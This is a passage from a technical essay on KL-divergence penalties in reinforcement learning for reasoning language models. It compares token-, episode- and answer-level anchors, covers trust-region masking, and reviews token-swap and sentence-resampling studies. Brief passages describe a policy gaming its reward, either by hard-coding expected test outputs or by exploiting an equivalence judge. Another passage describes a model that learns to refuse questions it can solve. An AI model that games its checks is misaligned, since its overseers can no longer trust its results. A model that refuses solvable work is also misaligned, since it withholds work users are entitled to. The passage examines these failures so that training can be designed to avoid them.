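| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO's large gains on the 30-billion-parameter model support the argument for the missing terms, but the ordinary token-level penalty beat it on the 4-billion-parameter model. Part of FRPO's advantage may reflect weak baseline runs, because with KL in the loss, the larger model scored less than half as much on AIME 2025 as the smaller one did, and barely more than it had before training. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

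### Reading the earlier ablations again

An ablation that differentiated $k_1$ as a loss cannot show whether anchoring helps, because it compared training without a penalty to the same training with added noise. In such an ablation, the measured divergence would not fall as β rises. The Skywork-OR1 experiment (He et al.) does not have this fault, since turning on the penalty reduced the divergence almost to zero. But its KL term was in the loss, so it tested a token-level penalty rather than an episode-level one.

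A correct episode-level penalty might not have rescued their run. At the same β, it would also penalize later divergence, most heavily on long traces. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs or outputs of code, with β = 0.1, and the run without a penalty beat the runs with each of the four placements, including the correct one. The ablations are good evidence against a particular token-level loss, but the main evidence that an episode-level penalty would do better comes from Yao and colleagues' largest model.

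A KL penalty can stabilise training even if its gradient is incorrect for the episode-level objective. When Shah and colleagues trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, they let the model that generated the data lag behind the policy. Training was unstable without a KL term, but either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised it at β = 0.005. This fits the Ring-Zero result, where $k_3$ prevented a collapse.

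### Trust regions over long outputs

Length causes a similar problem for trust regions, which limit the distance from the copy that generated the data and not from the reference. Before an update, the trainer estimates the improvement from that copy's outputs. The estimate ignores the fact that the updated policy will write different prefixes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong it can be. If δ is the largest token-level KL at any prefix, the classical bound for an output of $T$ tokens is

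$$|\text{error}|\le T(T-1)\,\delta.$$

The bound grows roughly with the square of the trace's length because every token adds to the error, and later tokens follow prefixes that have had more positions at which to diverge. With δ = 10⁻⁴ nats, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. The larger bound guarantees nothing because the reward cannot exceed 1, but the actual error may still be small.

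Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds. One grows with $T^{3/2}$ and gives 35 in the same example. Another also uses the divergence between the distributions of complete outputs, and gives 8.2 if that divergence is 0.01 nats. With a second measure of distance, the best bound falls to 4.1, which is still above the maximum reward. At this length, the $T^{3/2}$ bound falls below 1 only if δ is less than about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

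All these bounds depend on the largest token-level divergence, which can be high even when the average is low. If two models differ by 1 nat after one rare prefix and agree everywhere else, a rarer prefix makes the average smaller, but the maximum stays at 1 nat. PPO's clipping does not limit the maximum either. Suppose the sampling engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9, perhaps because rounding sent the token through a different part of the network. The ratio is 900. If the output has a negative advantage, the clip does not apply, and the trainer pushes the token down with 900 times the usual weight.

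Li and colleagues therefore propose *sequence masking*. The trainer computes the KL at every token and discards the whole output if the KL at any token exceeds a threshold. Ignoring only that token would leave the later tokens in the update, even though the current policy might rarely produce the prefix before them. Discarding the whole output removes all the gradients that depend on that prefix, though it does not bring the two models closer.

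The averaged test in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is more lenient than the one Li and colleagues propose. A single token with a ratio of 900 has an absolute log-ratio of 6.8, which adds only 0.0004 to the average over 16,000 tokens, so the output would probably pass DeepSeek's test and fail theirs. DeepSeek's test also does not mask outputs with a positive advantage, because bad outputs from a very different policy are thought the most likely to mislead training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that masking stabilised some runs that would otherwise have been unstable.

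A strict test that discards an output if any token exceeds the threshold will discard long outputs more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, about 90 per cent of 1,000-token outputs pass but only 20 per cent of 16,000-token ones do. The model would then learn mostly from short outputs.

A limit on the running total of divergence would waste less data. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two distributions of prefixes at a given position is the expected sum of the token-level divergences before it. A trainer could add these up from the start of the output and ignore only the tokens after the total passes a budget. An output that passed the budget at its 12,000th token would still contribute most of its text. The budget would also reflect that early divergence matters more, because it affects more of the tokens that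 follow. In one of Li and colleagues' bounds, with their example values, divergence at the first of 4,096 tokens counts about six times as much as the same divergence 100 tokens from the end.

### What the episode-level penalty costs

The main drawback is noise. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, a single log-ratio typically varies by about 0.14 around its mean, and the sum of 16,000 independent log-ratios varies by about 18 nats. A token-level loss penalizes the first token only for its own log-ratio, but the episode-level gradient multiplies that token's update by the entire sum. If the first choice led to 5 extra nats of divergence, as *b* did, that would be hard to detect from a handful of samples.

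To reduce the noise, Tang and Munos drop the log-ratios of earlier tokens, as in the derivation above, which removes almost half the terms. They also subtract the average total of the other outputs for the same prompt. Each change sped up their distillation compared with the plain episode-level gradient, but neither removes the randomness in later tokens.

Stale data makes the noise much worse. An exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in an output. If each ratio is 1.001, the product over 16,000 tokens is about 9 million. Trainers use token-level ratios instead, which keeps the weights manageable but makes the gradient biased again. Even $k_1$ in the reward is therefore correct only for fresh samples, and large systems often generate outputs while updating the policy, so their samples can be stale.

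The second drawback is that any summed penalty discourages long outputs, so the policy could skip a useful check because the added penalty would outweigh the benefit. Averaging the penalty over the output would remove this pressure, but the policy could then lower its average by adding predictable filler.

Yao and colleagues tried a different adjustment in a version of FRPO based on $k_3$, whose penalties are never negative. For each token remaining in the output, they subtracted the average per-token penalty, so that only unusual divergence counted. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this lowered pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including from 84.8 to 68.3 on MATH500. They suspect the average was too crude an estimate of the expected penalty.

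Agent tasks are more complicated because their episodes include search results, error messages and other text that the policy did not write. The tool produces this text with the same probability whichever model called it, so the text contributes nothing to the episode's log-ratio. A trainer who forgets to exclude it would be comparing how well the two models predict the tool's output. With $k_1$ in the reward, a policy that predicts search results better than the reference would be penalized for it. On a 2,000-token result, an average advantage of 0.01 nats per token would add 20 nats to the penalty.

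Even when tool text is excluded, the KL penalty still covers what the policy writes afterwards. If a query returns an unfamiliar page and the policy and the reference model respond to it very differently, the episode-level gradient penalizes the query for that divergence. This follows from the objective, since the policy generated the query. But the same query can return different pages, which adds another source of noise to the penalty.

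## The case for anchoring the final answer

An episode-level penalty is noisy and discourages length because it covers every token of the trace. If only the final answer matters, a trainer could instead use the answer-level KL, which compares how often the policy and the reference reach each answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. A short identity gives the difference between the two KLs.

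### Splitting the divergence

A model can reach the same answer through many traces, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi(y|x)=\sum_z \pi(z|x)\,\pi(y|x,z).$$

The token chain rule splits an episode in the order in which the model writes it. The probability of an episode also factors the other way, into the probability of its answer and the probability of its trace given that answer. Taking the log-ratio of the two models and averaging over the policy's episodes gives

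$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z,y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y|x)\big)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)}_{\text{answer term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z|x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x,y)\big)\Big]}_{\text{trace term}}.$$

The answer term is the answer-level KL. The trace term compares the routes by which the two models reach the same answer. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, use the same identity for agents and group outputs by the next step each one selects.

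Neither term can be negative, so the answer-level KL is at most the episode-level KL. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any set of answers therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the episode-level value. To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points from this bound, the episode-level KL must be no more than 0.02 nats, an average of about a millionth of a nat per token over 16,000 tokens. At 2 nats, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits how much the answers can differ.

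The episode-level KL can be large even when the distribution over answers hasn't changed. Suppose training changes only the wording of a trace, so that the policy writes "hence" where the reference would write "so". If 1,000 tokens each diverge by 0.02 nats, the episode-level KL is 20 nats. If the wording doesn't affect the answer, the answer term is zero and all 20 nats are in the trace term.

Now suppose that the model chooses between two methods early in the trace, and each method always leads to a different answer. The reference picks the first method with probability 0.1 and the policy picks it with probability 0.9. Everything else stays the same. The divergence is

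$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 1.76\ \text{nats},$$

all of it in the answer term, and most answers change. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, this is 0.0018 nats per token, about an eleventh of what the harmless rewording adds.

If both methods always led to the same answer, the KL from the same switch would still be 1.76 nats, but all of it would be in the trace term. The token probabilities at the choice are the same whether or not the methods agree, so a rule that weights tokens by their probabilities or entropy would treat both cases identically. The cases differ in how the choice affects the answer, which *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes with a sequence of distributions, each giving the probability of every answer after the first $k$ steps of the trace. At the choice, the distribution jumps if the methods lead to different answers and otherwise stays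 the same.

### The same optimum for both penalties

Suppose the reward depends only on the answer. Substituting the identity into the training objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)R(y)-\beta\,(\text{answer term})-\beta\,(\text{trace term}).$$

Changing the traces behind an answer cannot change the reward, so the policy does best to make the trace term zero by keeping the reference's traces for each answer. The rest depends only on the answer distribution and rearranges to

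$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y|x)\big),\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(R(y)/\beta)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The KL is zero when the policy's answers follow $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

An answer-level penalty has no trace term, and the remaining expression is the same as for the episode-level penalty, so at the same β the two produce exactly the same answer distribution. The episode-level penalty also keeps the reference's distribution of traces for each answer, while the answer-level penalty allows any traces that lead to that answer distribution.

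The optimum also preserves the reference's relative probabilities among equally good answers. If the reference gives the two correct answers probabilities of 3 and 1 per cent, an optimal policy that is always correct gives them 75 and 25 per cent.

Perfect accuracy requires little divergence from the reference. One way to reach it is to discard the reference's wrong outputs and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the reference succeeds with probability $p$, every correct output becomes $1/p$ times as likely. Each log-ratio is then $-\ln p$, and so is their average, the KL divergence. For $p=0.01$ this is 4.6 nats, whether the trace has 100 tokens or 16,000.

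This policy spends its divergence only where it affects success. Let $S$ be the reference's chance of ending with a correct answer after a given prefix. The ideal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each next token by the factor by which that token changes $S$:

$$\pi^*(o_t|x,o_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t|x,o_{<t})\,\frac{S(o_{\le t})}{S(o_{<t})}.$$

Suppose $S$ starts at 0.01, a good choice of method raises it to 0.5, and later steps raise it to 1. The choice of method then contributes ln 50, or 3.9 nats, and the later steps contribute ln 2, or 0.7 nats. Tokens that do not affect success contribute nothing. In theory, then, an ordinary summed penalty lets the policy change the tokens that matter, even without any of the weighting rules.

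*In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) trains towards a closely related target, the distribution of traces the model would write if it were given the correct answer along with the question. This distribution serves as the teacher, and the model learns to write such traces from the question alone.

The formula also describes what reference resets do in the ideal case. Song and Zhu show that if each round of training reaches its optimum and the reference is then replaced, $m$ rounds at coefficient $\beta_0$ give the same result as one round at $\beta_0/m$ against the original reference. R1-Zero had 26 rounds with β = 0.001, which in the ideal case would be equivalent to a fixed penalty of about 0.00004.

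### Why training departs from the optimum

Song and Zhu tested the formula by training Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in two agent tasks, with seven options at each state in one task and four in the other. They estimated the policy's choices from 4,096 samples per state. After they fitted one scale factor for each task, the predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 and 0.89.

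The scale factors were 3.04 and 3.45, so the policy had moved only as far as the optimum for a penalty about three times as strong. The factor came close to 1 when β was at least 1.5, or when the product of learning rate and updates per round was eight times as large. Too little training therefore seems to explain most of the shortfall. The models wrote at most 32 tokens and no reasoning trace, so the experiment is weak evidence about long traces.

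Recipes for reasoning models use much smaller coefficients. At β = 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. No finite run gets near that, so the policy's behaviour depends mainly on the path training takes.

Training makes many changes that the reward does not require. If one output in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO reinforces its notation and phrasing along with its reasoning. These accidental preferences for wording cancel out over enough samples, but some remain after each update. Divergence can therefore build up in the trace term, where only a weak penalty opposes it.

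The penalty's pull can also fade when the policy is far from the reference. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study training that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for a refusal. They split the KL into a term for the decision to answer or refuse and terms for the text that follows. Let $s$ be the policy's probability of answering, $v$ the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ the reference's log-odds. The gradient of the decision term with respect to $v$ is

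$$s(1-s)(v-v_0).$$

Suppose the reference answers 88 per cent of the time. When the policy answers half the time, the decision term is 0.43 nats and its gradient is 0.50 in size. When the policy answers once in 1,000 times, the decision term rises to 2.1 nats, but its gradient falls to 0.009. The reward's gradient also shrinks, because it contains the same factor $s(1-s)$.

If each question had its own parameter, the policy would still learn to answer the questions it was likely enough to get right. Real models share parameters between questions, so losses on hard questions can teach a model to refuse easy ones. In Che and colleagues' experiment, within ten updates a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

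An answer-level anchor would have the same weakness, because the decision term is an answer-level KL with two possible outcomes. With KL(reference ‖ policy), the pull toward the reference does not fade when an answer becomes rare. GRPO's usual loss follows that direction of the KL at each token, but a small group of samples may not contain the rare token.

### Answer-level and answer-span KL

A cheaper alternative keeps the token-level penalty but applies it only to the answer's tokens. This is the answer-span KL, which appears when the episode is split in the order of writing:

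$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{episode}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x)\big)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x,z)\big)\Big]}_{\text{answer-span KL}}.$$

The answer-span KL measures whether the policy and the reference would write the same answer after the same trace. If the trace ends with "so x = 7", both will almost certainly write 7, even if the reference would rarely have reasoned its way to 7. The answer-span KL therefore misses changes to the answer that result from changes in the trace, and in a reasoning model these are probably the majority.

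| Change in the policy | Episode-level KL | Answer-level KL | Answer-span KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording 1,000 tokens | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching to a method with a different answer | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Switching to a method with the same answer | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping the answers to two traces | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

In the last row, both models write the same two traces, each half the time. The policy gives answer A after the first trace and B after the second, each with probability 0.99, while the reference does the reverse. Both models therefore give each answer half the time overall, so the answer-level KL is zero, even though they almost always give opposite answers after the same trace.

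The answer-span KL is more useful when a policy's answers stop depending on its reasoning. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied training without known solutions, where an output earns a reward if its answer agrees with those of other outputs. Accuracy rose and then collapsed as the model began giving the same final answer across whole batches, whatever the question. They attribute the collapse to updates that directly make popular answer tokens more likely.

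Their method still computes the reward from the answers but blocks the reward's gradient on the answer tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 43.25 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.42 for majority voting and 43.90 for training with known solutions. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking the gradient.

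An answer-span penalty would discourage the same shortcut. If the reference gives the popular answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the policy's trace, a policy that always writes that answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference on the answer. But the penalty would not detect a policy that also learned to argue for the popular answer in its trace.

### Estimating the probability of an answer

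The policy's probability for a sampled trace is easy to compute, but the probability of an answer requires a sum over every trace that could lead to it. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) approximates this sum by sampling several traces and scoring the answer after each. The paper uses this estimate to generate better answers from a trained model, by choosing answer tokens that are likely after several different traces.

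Averaging an answer's probability over sampled traces gives an unbiased estimate, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, and the KL is calculated from the logarithm. Suppose an answer has probability 1 after half of the traces and 0.01 after the other half. The true probability is 0.505, and its logarithm is −0.68. The estimated logarithm averages −2.3 with one trace and −0.95 with four.

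For questions with short answers, the trainer can estimate the model's distribution over answers by sampling outputs and counting how often each answer appears. This works because the outputs contain few distinct answers, even though the number of possible traces is enormous. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that even large samples from their base models contained fewer than 50 distinct answers per mathematics question on average.

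The estimated frequencies would be enough to train with. By the same argument as for the episode-level penalty, the gradient of the answer-level KL is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o|x)\right].$$

The trainer can therefore replace the reward with

$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\hat p_\theta(y)}{\hat p_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\hat p_\theta$ and $\hat p_{\text{ref}}$ are the estimated frequencies of the answer. Every output with the same answer gets the same penalty, whatever its length or wording. If the right answer has gone from 1 to 50 per cent of outputs, each output that contains it loses 3.9β. If a common wrong answer has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent, each output that contains it gains 0.69β. The random variation in thousands of token-level log-ratios no longer matters, though errors in the counts take its place.

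The main drawback of anchoring the final answer is that the reference has to generate its own traces, whereas in ordinary training it only scores the policy's. Reweighting the policy's traces to estimate the reference's answers would avoid this, but it would bring back the unstable products of probability ratios that make stale data hard to correct. A frozen reference has to be sampled only once per prompt, before training begins, but each reset of the reference would require new samples.

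Estimating the probability of a rare answer requires a large sample. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 85 per cent of groups of 16 outputs and from 53 per cent of groups of 64. If the answer is missing from the reference's sample, its estimated log-ratio is infinite. Song and Zhu avoid this by adding a *pseudocount* to the count for every possible answer, 0.5 in one of their calculations. With 50 possible answers, that is equivalent to adding 25 samples, which is negligible beside 4,096 real samples but makes up 28 per cent of the total if there are only 64.

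Taking 4,096 samples for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH would require about 31 million outputs from the reference model, roughly six times as many as R1-Zero generated in its whole training run. A trainer would probably have to accept rougher estimates, group the rare answers together or apply the anchor to a small set of prompts.

### Deciding when two answers are the same

Counting answers works only if the trainer can identify equivalent ones. Song and colleagues used a program that treats mathematically equivalent expressions as the same answer. Without it, a policy that wrote 0.5 where the reference wrote 1/2 would appear to have changed its answer.

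The problem is worse for programs and free-form text. As Arzhantsev and colleagues point out, two programs can implement the same algorithm with different variable names, control flow or helper functions, and two proofs can establish the same claim through different lemmas. Nearly every sample may then be a unique string, which makes string counts almost useless for estimating how often the models reach the same solution. The trainer needs *equivalence classes*, groups of outputs that count as the same answer.

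Grouping answers can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, because the KL no longer counts shifts in probability within a group. The choice of groups therefore determines which changes the anchor penalizes. Suppose a trainer groups programs by whether they pass the test cases. A program that solves the problem and one that just returns the expected outputs then fall in the same group. The policy could switch entirely from real solutions to this exploit without changing the answer-level KL. To catch the exploit, the trainer has to separate programs that receive the same reward, perhaps by comparing their outputs on additional inputs.

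For prose, a language model could judge whether two responses mean the same thing. Song and Zhu cite work by Farquhar and colleagues that clusters responses by meaning to measure a model's uncertainty. But a policy could exploit the judge, because an output wrongly placed in a familiar group would escape the penalty.

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty depend on what tokens mean, without grouping whole answers. It replaces KL with an approximation of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other, with similar tokens counted as close together. If the reference would write "cat", a policy that writes "kitten" is closer to it than one that writes "table".

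This would reduce the penalty for substituting synonyms, but it still compares next-token distributions one position at a time. Two different derivations of the same answer could still incur a large penalty, while changing a 7 to an 8 in an equation could incur a small one.

### Penalising only the trace

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give a theoretical reason for penalising the trace and leaving the answer free, the opposite of an answer-level anchor. They want to train on problems such as proofs, where an example solution $y^*$ exists but no program can check a new one. Their method, JEPO, trains the model to make $y^*$ more likely.

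Because the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$ is hard to estimate, JEPO raises a lower bound on it:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\big].$$

This approach works because single-trace estimates err downward, so raising them also raises a lower bound on the true value. Each trace earns a reward equal to the log-probability of the example solution given that trace, and the model also learns to write the solution by imitation. Averaging the probabilities over several traces before taking the logarithm tightens the bound.

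Adding a KL penalty on the trace alone gives another lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(z|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x)\big)\ \le\ \log\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x)\,\pi_\theta(y^*|x,z).$$

The right side is the log-probability of the example solution if the reference wrote the trace and the policy wrote the answer. The inequality follows from multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $\pi_\theta(z|x)$, which turns the sum into an average over the policy's traces, and then moving the logarithm inside the average. Statisticians call the left side a *variational lower bound*. It treats the trace as a hidden variable and uses the policy to find traces that explain the answer.

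For a fixed way of writing answers, the bound is tightest when

$$\pi_\theta(z|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x)\,\pi_\theta(y^*|x,z).$$

The policy then writes the reference's traces, but favours those that make the solution likely. If it also answers as the reference would, these are exactly the traces leading to $y^*$ that the episode-level optimum keeps. So, in theory, penalising only the trace need not conflict with reaching the right answer.

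The derivation requires a coefficient of 1 on the trace penalty. In practice, Tang, Wang and colleagues penalise the full output, trace and answer together, with β = 0.001. They found that this small penalty helped to prevent the output format from breaking down and limited drift from noisy updates. With a coefficient of β instead of 1, the best trace distribution becomes

$$\pi_\theta(z|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x)\,\pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)^{1/\beta}.$$

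At β = 0.001, if two traces are equally likely under the reference, one that gives the solution a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.00004 times the weight of one that gives it a probability of 1. The reference's probabilities then have little influence. JEPO also rescales its advantages, which changes the exponent, but the theory for a coefficient of 1 still does not describe the penalty in use.

On MATH, the version of JEPO that averages over several traces reached about the same test performance as reinforcement learning with a symbolic checker. Those runs applied the KL penalty to the full output, so they do not show whether penalising the trace alone would work better.

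JEPO also has trouble with equivalent answers. If many strings count as correct, its objective requires their total probability after each trace. Tang, Wang and colleagues note that listing all of these strings takes a lot of computation and may be impossible. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage when a good checker exists.

### What an answer-level anchor might be for

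We know of no published reasoning model trained with a true answer-level KL anchor, though one may exist. Existing methods use answer frequencies for other purposes. Song and Zhu measure the distribution of outcomes but train with the usual token-by-token penalty. Ye and colleagues reward common answers but define their KL penalty over the full output.

The method of Song and colleagues comes closest to what an answer-level anchor would need. They count how often each answer $a$ to a question has appeared during training, $N(a)$, and add a bonus proportional to $\min(1,\sqrt{1/N(a)})$. To stop the policy from collecting the bonus by attaching odd answers to unchanged reasoning, they block the gradient on the answer tokens. The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Subtracting a constant, so that frequent answers lose reward,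 worked better. Their KL penalty still covers the trace and the answer together. An answer-level anchor could use the same kind of count, but would compare it with how often the reference model gives that answer instead of favouring rare answers.

One obvious objection is that training is supposed to change the answer distribution, so when the reward is reliable, an answer-level anchor penalises the improvement itself. At β = 0.001, raising accuracy from 1 to 100 per cent incurs a penalty of only 0.005, but such a weak penalty gives little protection. At β = 0.22, the optimal policy would be correct only about half the time. The anchor also does not constrain how the policy reasons, so it cannot keep traces readable.

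Anchoring the final answer makes more sense for questions on which the reward provides no guidance. When every output for a question is wrong, any change in the policy's answers comes from training on other questions. Song and colleagues found that, on questions the policy had not yet solved, training produced fewer distinct answers than the same number of samples from the base model. Training also solved fewer of the training questions than repeated sampling from the base model did. Both happened even though the training objective included a KL penalty on the full output.

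An answer-level anchor on those unsolved questions would directly oppose the loss of variety, while leaving the policy free to learn new ways of reasoning. The penalty would also be small if the policy later started to succeed. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, without changing the relative frequencies of the wrong answers, adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.004, while the expected reward rises by 0.099.

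## Does divergence in the trace predict a change in the answer?

The episode-level KL splits into an answer term and a trace term, so a trace can diverge without changing the answer. The split doesn't show how often this happens. If divergence in the trace usually changes the answer, a token-level penalty is a reasonable substitute for an answer-level one, which is much harder to compute. If most of the divergence is rewording, the penalty restricts the policy for little benefit.

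### Swapping tokens between two models

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured where reinforcement learning changes a model. At each position in the trained model's outputs, they compared its next-token distribution with its base model's using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. JS divergence is symmetric, and it never exceeds log 2, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate.

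They studied two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and one with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that restricts the policy more tightly. On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 per cent for the SimpleRL model. Average divergence was highest near the start of the output, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. A model fine-tuned to imitate written solutions diverged from the base model at many more positions, so not every kind of fine-tuning concentrates its changes in so few places.

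Meng and colleagues tested whether the divergent positions account for the gain in accuracy. They let one model write most of an output and sampled a token from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold between 0.03 and 0.1. After a set number of these interventions, the first model finished the output alone. The table lists how many interventions were needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy, counting only those that changed the token.

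| Trained model | Problems | Main writer | Tokens changed | Share of output | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2 | Over 25 |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5 | Under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3 | Over 14 |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7 | Under 4 |
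| DAPO | AIME 2024 | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2 | Over 44 |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 | Under 8.5 |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5 | Over 33 |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32 | Under 4.5 |

Changing 29 tokens was enough to erase the SimpleRL model's entire gain on AIME 2024. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token accounted for the gain. Mistral-Small-24B, a model from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

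Most of the swapped tokens were plausible in context, and many looked interchangeable to a human reader. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the DAPO model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time. A change that looks like rewording can therefore alter the reasoning that follows. But each output contained many swaps, so the experiment does not show how often a single synonym swap matters.

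The gain had to come from positions where the two models differ, because sampling from one instead of the other changes nothing where their distributions are the same. The experiment does show that the many small divergences below the threshold contribute little. Meng and colleagues also swapped tokens at random positions, which raised accuracy only slowly. This is a weak control, because the models nearly agree at most random positions and the count of swaps included those that left the token unchanged. A better test would compare positions with equal divergence to see whether some affect the answer more than others.

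Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that divergence measures a token's importance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on the tokens whose distributions had changed most since the previous policy, and average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent. Putting the extra weight on the tokens that had changed least raised it almost as much, to 44.9 per cent.

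Positions where the models agree add almost nothing to a KL penalty. Because the changes are concentrated, even a penalty that weights every token equally falls mainly on the small share of tokens that produce the gain. This may help explain why a small coefficient could limit accuracy in the Skywork-OR1 experiment.

### Regenerating the trace from each sentence

Token swaps reveal the combined effect of many changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of one sentence at a time. They kept the trace up to sentence $S_i$ and had the model write the rest 100 times. They did the same from just before $S_i$, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place, and kept the continuations in which $T_i$ differed in meaning. The importance of the sentence is

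$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\text{answer}\,|\,S_{<i},\,T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer}\,|\,S_{\le i})\big).$$

Like the answer-level KL, this is a KL divergence between answer distributions, but the distributions come from one model given two versions of a trace instead of from two models.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect trace, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backed away from an earlier conclusion, had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences.

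An older method gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence, forces an immediate answer and measures how much the answers change. By this measure, calculations matter most. One of the 20 traces shows why the rankings differ. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering does not detect this rise, because the model has not yet done the calculation. The later calculations are necessary, but the model will probably carry them out once it has chosen the plan.

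The results fit those of Meng and colleagues, who found mostly numerals and operators at low-divergence positions and more reasoning-related words at high-divergence ones. But Bogdan and colleagues did not compare a trained model with its reference, so they did not test whether token-level KL is higher in the sentences that affect the answer.

With 20 traces, differences between types of sentence are more reliable than the score of any one sentence. If five answers are common, two sets of 100 samples from the same distribution will differ by about 0.04 nats on average by chance, and discarding similar replacements increases this difference by making the samples smaller. The method can also miss a sentence that matters, because replacing the first appearance of an idea has little effect if the model would have reached the same idea a few lines later. It also takes a lot of computation, since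 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences is 14,400 for one trace.

### Cutting and editing traces

Cutting a trace short takes less compute. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75, 50 or 25 per cent of each trace and then prompted the model to answer. Accuracy hardly changed with 75 per cent of the trace, and nearly half of the correct answers stayed correct with 25 per cent. Some wrong answers also became right, so accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change.

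In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and tracked the model's confidence in its answer. They tested open models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google on mathematics, logic and science problems. They kept only traces where the reasoning substantially raised confidence, which excluded questions the model could answer without reasoning.

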